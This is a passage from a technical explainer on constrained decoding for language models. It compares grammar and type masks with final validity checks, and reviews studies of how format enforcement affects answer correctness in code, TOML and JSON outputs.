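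Compared with token-by-token enforcement, five copies raised the share of JSON documents conforming to their schema from 78% to 90%, and the time from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds. The JSON monitor was too lenient, so the extra copies also helped avoid dead ends. On two tasks with exact monitors, generating molecules and matching patterns, five copies did no better than one, so better fidelity doesn't necessarily improve the score.

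### Learning the correction in advance

A program can also estimate h before it handles any requests. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) presented SHIM, which trains a small model for each grammar on 1,000 outputs of the language model. At every step of these outputs, SHIM records the next token, the parser's state and whether the whole output was valid. The small model learns to predict the chance that the output will be valid after each allowed token, and during generation SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by these predictions.

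One published example has 17 valid five-digit strings: 00000 and every string of zeros and ones that begins with 1. If the model gives them all the same probability, each should appear 1/17 of the time. With a mask, 00000 appears half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros. The ideal correction reduces the probability of a first 0 from 1/2 to 1/17.

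SHIM reduced the KL divergence by a factor of up to 113 compared with masking, and it added almost no time to generation. Compared with grammar-aligned decoding, the reduction was as high as 235-fold, but that method had only 100 samples per grammar, far too few for it to converge. SHIM keeps the mask, so its outputs remain valid no matter how bad the predictions are, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the distribution of those outputs.

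Kim and colleagues instead train the language model itself to imitate the conditional distribution, then reject invalid outputs. Let g be the conditional distribution, a′ the trained model, g′ the distribution of accepted outputs and A the acceptance rate. They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g') + \log\frac{1}{A}.$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so bringing the trained model closer to the conditional distribution lowers the upper bounds on both the remaining distortion and the number of retries. In one test, each 30-token text had to contain the word "amazing". The original model produced such a text once in 435 tries, and the trained model did so in 41.6% of tries. Training took 800,000 sampled texts, so it only makes sense for a constraint that a program uses very often.

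Asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but the word then mostly appeared near the beginning, and the texts resembled each other more. *GrammarRL* gives up exact fidelity on purpose. It trains the model under the mask to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and penalises it for moving too far from the original model.

### What a generator must be able to produce

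Type theory has a way to express part of the fidelity promise. An ordinary refinement type limits what a program may return. Coverage types, which Zhe Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for programs that generate random test inputs, describe what a program must be able to return. They use square brackets instead of braces:

```
{v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 5000}    every result is in this range
[v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 5000]    every number in this range is a possible result
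```

A program that always returns a refund of one cent has the first type but not the second, as does a decoder whose over-strict monitor requires four digits, since it can never return 620. A generator that can return any integer has only the second type. Subtyping is also reversed for the second type. A program that can return every amount from 1 to 5000 can replace one that only has to cover 1 to 100, so the narrower predicate must imply the wider one.

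*ChopChop* gives a closely related definition for decoders, in which constrained decoding is complete if it returns every valid string with positive probability. This holds if the monitor never rejects a prefix that can be extended to a valid string, the sampler gives every allowed token a positive probability, and the length limit leaves room for every valid string. The probability of a valid string is then a product of positive token probabilities. Discarding improbable tokens can make decoding incomplete, and always choosing the most probable token nearly always does.

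Coverage concerns only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. The masked decoder that returns "ba" 40% of the time covers both valid strings, and so does an exact sampler that returns it 6.25% of the time. A coverage type would therefore catch a monitor that silently makes small refunds impossible, but it wouldn't catch one that makes them far too common.

### Repeatable output

Many programs turn random sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, so the decoder always picks the most probable token. In principle, the output then depends only on the prompt. A hosted model's output can still vary slightly, because the server may group requests differently each time, which changes the rounding errors in its calculations. Repeatable output makes errors easier to reproduce and lets a program reuse earlier results.

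Decoding at temperature zero doesn't make outputs valid. In the example with "a" and "ba", an unmasked decoder at temperature zero always writes "a" and then another "a", which is invalid, whereas random sampling produces a valid output in 6.4% of attempts. A mask prevents invalid output but doesn't ensure that the decoder finds the most probable valid value. With the three refund amounts above, the masked decoder starts with a 6 and returns 620, although 4700 is 99 times as probable under the model.

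A repeatable output can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct refund a probability of 30% and a wrong but valid one 60%. A decoder that always takes the most probable value will return the wrong refund every time, whereas random sampling returns the correct one some of the time. Sampling exactly from the model's distribution over valid outputs wouldn't solve this either. If the remaining 10% of outputs are invalid, excluding them raises the correct refund from 30% to 33% and the wrong one from 60% to 67%.

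## How enforcement affects the correctness of answers

Excluding invalid outputs should make the correct answer more likely, if that answer is valid. Researchers have measured gains in correctness, but also large losses. A mask influences everything the model writes after the first blocked token. Programmers who add a mask often change the prompt too, which can affect correctness more than the mask does.

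### Regenerating programs that fail to compile

The main positive result for code comes from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, whose TypeScript decoder more than halved compilation errors. The researchers also ran the generated programs against unit tests, which check whether a function returns the expected results.

The experiments covered the same six models, on HumanEval and a second set of short problems, MBPP. The models wrote functions from a description, translated them from Python, or repaired programs that had not compiled. The average relative increase in the share of programs that passed their tests was 3.5% for writing, 5.0% for translation and 37% for repair. When writing HumanEval programs, for example, Qwen2.5 32B improved from 79.6% to 81.8%. The increase for repair is large partly because weak models started low. Gemma 2 2B, for example, went from 11.6%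 to 20.9% on HumanEval.

Many type errors are small slips in otherwise sound programs. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that loops to find a number's largest divisor but returns nothing if the loop finds none. The monitor blocked the function from ending without a return value, and the model added `return 1`. For Qwen2.5 32B, 21 programs in the writing task compiled only after the decoder regenerated them with constraints, and 15 of these passed their tests. Constraints increased the median generation time by an average of 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

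### Constraining every program from the start

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* re-tested the same decoder on the same six models, using three temperatures and ten runs per setting. This gave about 57,000 programs for HumanEval, and two of the models generated another 47,000 for MBPP. Unconstrained decoding produced more correct programs in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at temperature 0.1, 82.3% of unconstrained programs passed their tests, compared with 72.3% of constrained ones.

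The results seem contradictory, but the experiments applied the constraints to different programs. The original experiment regenerated only the programs that had failed to compile. Such programs fail their tests anyway, so this procedure can't lower the score. The re-test constrained every program from the first token. Both experiments included HumanEval at temperature 1, with limits of 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds. These are the shares of correct programs:

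| Model | Original: unconstrained | Original: failures regenerated with constraints | Re-test: unconstrained | Re-test: all programs constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 28.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
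| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 74.7% |

The unconstrained results agree to within three percentage points, so the disagreement comes from how each experiment used the constraints. This decoder helps as a fallback for programs that have already failed, but does harm when it also restricts programs that would have compiled without it.

The repair task roughly shows how many programs a second attempt would have fixed without constraints. When given the program and the compiler's error message, Qwen2.5 32B turned 65.4% of the six models' non-compiling HumanEval programs into correct ones, while Gemma 2 2B did so for 11.6%. For a strong model, much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempt.

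### How an over-strict monitor derails a program

The type monitor rejects some TypeScript features, including user-defined types, most imports and calls to functions declared later in the program. In the re-test, it rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the official compiler had accepted.

In one of these programs, the model had to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the constraint, it called a function `isPalindrome` in the main loop and defined it below, which TypeScript allows. The monitor recognizes only functions that have already been declared, so it accepts `is`, which could become the built-in `isNaN`, but blocks `isPalindrome`. With the constraint, the model completed the name as `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number". It then tried to put the palindrome test into a helper function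 called `isN`, which the program never calls. The result compiles but gives the wrong counts. In other cases, this kind of blocking led the model to repeat a token or phrase until it reached a limit.

To measure how far constraints push a model into improbable text, the researchers compared the average log-probability per token of constrained and unconstrained programs. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable for 22% of tasks, and 76% of tasks showed no clear difference. For Gemma 2 2B, programs that hit a limit were especially improbable. When both methods produced a correct program, the probabilities were nearly identical.

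The researchers attribute the lower scores mainly to programs that run out of time or tokens, but this explains only part of the loss for Qwen2.5 32B. At temperature 0.1, 3.5% of its constrained HumanEval programs hit a limit, while the share of correct programs was ten percentage points lower than without constraints. The share that compiled but failed their tests rose from 15.8% without constraints to 18.6% with them. The monitor's code also crashed in some runs.

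### Training the model to fit the monitor

If a monitor can't accept everything a model likes to write, a developer can train the model to write what the monitor accepts. The researchers did this for two models, with a reward for each program that passed the monitor. The share of unconstrained HumanEval programs that passed it rose from 72% to 92%. The shares of correct programs at temperature 0.1 changed as follows:

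| Model and benchmark | Constrained, before | after | Unconstrained, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 48.5% |

Training recovered about half of the loss in correctness for Qwen2.5 32B. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the gap between constrained and unconstrained programs almost closed, but only because the unconstrained programs got worse. The reward did not depend on the unit tests, so a program that compiled but did the wrong thing received the same reward as a correct one. The training tasks also came from the two evaluation benchmarks, so the benefit on new tasks may be smaller.

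### What a complete monitor can do

To separate the effect of constraints from the effect of an over-strict monitor, the researchers turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A grammar can describe its syntax completely. They then made the grammar stricter in ways that leave every configuration expressible, for example by forbidding optional spaces. The table gives the share of generated files that matched the reference exactly, over 100 tasks with ten runs each:

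| Syntax monitor | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| no comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| no optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| no space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

With the complete monitor, the number of correct files rose by 54% for the smallest model and 2.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. The largest model gained nothing, since it made almost no syntax errors in the files it finished. A strict monitor, whose grammar forbade a single optional space, hurt this model the most. It lost 97% of its correct files, and nearly all its runs ended at the limit of 512 tokens or 60 seconds. The short time limit may exaggerate the loss, since 8% of the model's unconstrained runs also timed out.

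A monitor can therefore allow every value and still prevent a model from writing a particular one. An engine that forbade the space after each colon in the refund record would still allow every refund, but it could have a similar effect.

### The dispute over data formats

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the debate about JSON and similar formats by reporting that format restrictions harm reasoning. The reasoning tasks included school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), joining the last letters of several words, and tracking objects that people swap. The study compared free text with instructions to use a format and with JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular fields. Accuracy on these tasks generally fell as the restrictions became stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it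 narrowed the possible answers.

Some of the largest losses in accuracy occurred without any mask. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87.0% of the GSM8K problems when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 23.4% when the prompt also specified the fields. A parser rejected 60% of its JSON answers on this benchmark, which probably explains much of the drop. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before reasoning.

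Tam and colleagues also tested a newer service that enforces a full schema, with GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Free text | Format instructions | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Swapped objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The enforced schema did at least as well as instructions alone on all three tasks, and it beat free text on one of them. These results don't support the idea that masking itself is the main problem.

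dottxt, which sells constrained decoding, replied in 2024 that the study's constrained and unconstrained settings were not comparable, as *Constrained Decoding* recounts. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, later found mistakes in the prompts. Two prompts for the swapped-objects task listed seven options, A to G, and told the model to choose one of "these four choices". Some worked examples for the task came from an unrelated one, where the answer was "race".

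Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask. They ran the same format-requesting prompts with and without constrained decoding. These are averages for six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems, in four formats:

| | Valid format | Correct answer, in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | not applicable | 61.5% |
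| Format instructions | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format instructions and mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and the mask lowered it by less than two more. But the second column also counts correct answers in an invalid format, which a program may be unable to read. If validity and correctness were independent, 32% of outputs would be both valid and correct without the mask, compared with 51% with it. By that estimate, the mask is worthwhile for a program that needs the format.

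The instructions probably do harm by changing how much reasoning the model writes. Of the formatted answers, 71% were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all pairs. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, and this pattern was almost the same with and without the mask.

### Reasoning first, format afterwards

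A model can avoid most of this loss by reasoning in free text before it writes the formatted answer. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, the model answered in free text, and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. In the other, the model wrote hidden reasoning before its formatted answer, which helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11.

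Nguyen and colleagues need only one call. Their method, In-Writing, lets the model write freely until it draws the end token. Instead of stopping, the decoder then turns on a mask, and the model writes its final answer as JSON. This adds between 5 and 20 tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the shares of correct answers were:

| Task | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, text search for the answer | Free reasoning, second model extracts the answer | Free reasoning, then mask |
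|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 48.9% | 66.2% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| Last letters | 28.0% | 41.9% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Swapped objects | 15.7% | 1.0% | 27.0% | 39.2% |

The last three columns use identical reasoning and differ only in how the program extracts the answer, so improvements over the text search don't mean that the model reasoned better. The text search looks for a phrase such as "answer is:", and on the swapped-objects task it almost never found a correct answer after that phrase. In one case, the reasoning ended with the name "Helga", and the mask led the model to write the matching option, "A".

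The decoder has to switch to the mask at the right time. When an opening brace could also trigger the switch, accuracy in mathematics fell by more than 30%, because the decoder cut the reasoning off early.

*Constrained Decoding*, from the same group, proves that masking a final answer can't make the correct answer less likely if the reasoning before it stays the same. Masking divides the probability of a valid output by the factor K from the formula in *AdapTrack*. K is at most 1, so if the correct answer is a single valid string, its probability rises or stays the same. The probabilities of wrong but valid answers can rise too.

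In one comparison, a mask that allowed exactly four letters improved the last-letter results of all six models. Qwen3-1.7B went from 60.7% to 66.1%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8% to 89.9%. Limiting the answer's content, such as the number of letters, helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone. Results were much less stable when the reasoning was inside the JSON, where Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 27 points across prompts.

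The proof's assumptions fail in some cases where masks do harm. For example, if the shop owes 6200 cents, the correct amount violates the constraint. There can also be many correct ways to write a program, so a monitor that blocks `isPalindrome` may exclude the correct version the model was about to write.

The refund record puts the field `reason` last, so a model that starts directly with the record chooses the amount before it explains the choice. Tam and colleagues' results suggest avoiding this order. The shop can keep `reason` last if it lets the model work through the message and the order record in free text first.

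### Evidence on newer and larger models

Lee and colleagues found that format instructions caused little or no loss of accuracy in three newer commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. With JSON masks, Claude and Grok did slightly better on average than with free text. GPT-5.4 nano had no general problem with JSON either, but an XML mask reduced its accuracy in mathematics by 59 percentage points. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same XML prompt, compared with 29.5% for its successor. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

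These commercial models are small or fast versions. None of these studies tested the largest commercial models of late 2026, and the type-constrained experiments covered only open-weight models. Outside researchers can't easily run those experiments on closed models, because they generally can't apply their own masks to them.

The TOML results suggest that stronger models gain less from a mask but can still lose a great deal from a bad one. With only three models, this is weak evidence for a trend. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a schema can take up a considerable share of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, where the risk is a "wrong answer, valid schema".

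### Testing a mask before using it

Because the effect depends so much on the model, the prompt and the monitor, the shop should test its own combination. It needs a few hundred past requests for which staff have recorded the right outcome. These should include some requests with no valid refund, such as the one from the customer who is owed 6200 cents. The right outcome for those is to pass the case to a person, so the shop should count them separately.

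The shop first runs a quick test of the monitor. It generates records without a mask, keeps those that pass the final check, and runs the monitor over them. Any rejection is the monitor's error, even one over a single space. In the re-test, this method showed that the TypeScript monitor rejected 23% of one model's compiling programs.

The shop can then compare the mask with a final check, using the same prompt, model, temperature, and limits on time and tokens. A version that reasons freely before the masked record should have an unmasked counterpart that does the same. If the program regenerates only failed records with a mask, the fair comparison is an equal number of retries without one. The results might look like this for 1,000 requests that do have a valid refund:

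| Outcome | Mask | Final check, one try | Final check, up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid and correct | 930 | 925 | 955 |
| valid but wrong | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| finished but invalid | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| unfinished | 15 | 5 | 5 |

In this invented example, the mask and the check with three tries return almost the same number of valid records, 985 and 980, but the mask leads to more than twice as many wrong refunds, 55 compared with 25. This difference would not show in a report that gave only the share of valid records, or in a benchmark score that treats wrong and missing answers alike. The choice between the two can depend on what each error costs. If a wrong refund costs w and a failure that staff must handle costs f, the errors cost 55w + 15f with the mask and 25w + 20f with three tries. The mask is cheaper only if f is more than six times w.

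Small differences may be due to chance. Since both versions receive the same requests, the shop can count just the requests where one version was right and the other wrong. Suppose the mask was right in 30 such cases and the final check in 12. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Repeated runs of the same request are not independent, so each request should count only once.

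The failed outputs help explain the numbers. Long stretches of white space, comments, repeated phrases and placeholder answers suggest that the mask blocked what the model would otherwise have written. For instance, CodeLlama 34B started to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such function. The monitor blocked the call, and the model wrote `.toString` instead, followed by more and more calls to `split`, `reverse` and `join` until it ran out of time or tokens. When this happens, developers should find the first token that the mask blocked. If that token was acceptable, the monitor needs fixing. If it was a real error and the model couldn't recover, a fresh attempt is likely to work better than continuing from the same prefix.

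A mask is a good choice if the monitor rejects no acceptable records, the model often breaks the format without the mask, and wrong refunds don't become more common. For the refund record, these conditions probably favour a mask for the field names, the brackets and the use of digits. The Luhn clause belongs in the final check. The limit of 5000 cents could go in the mask or the final check, depending on how often customers in the test set were owed more.
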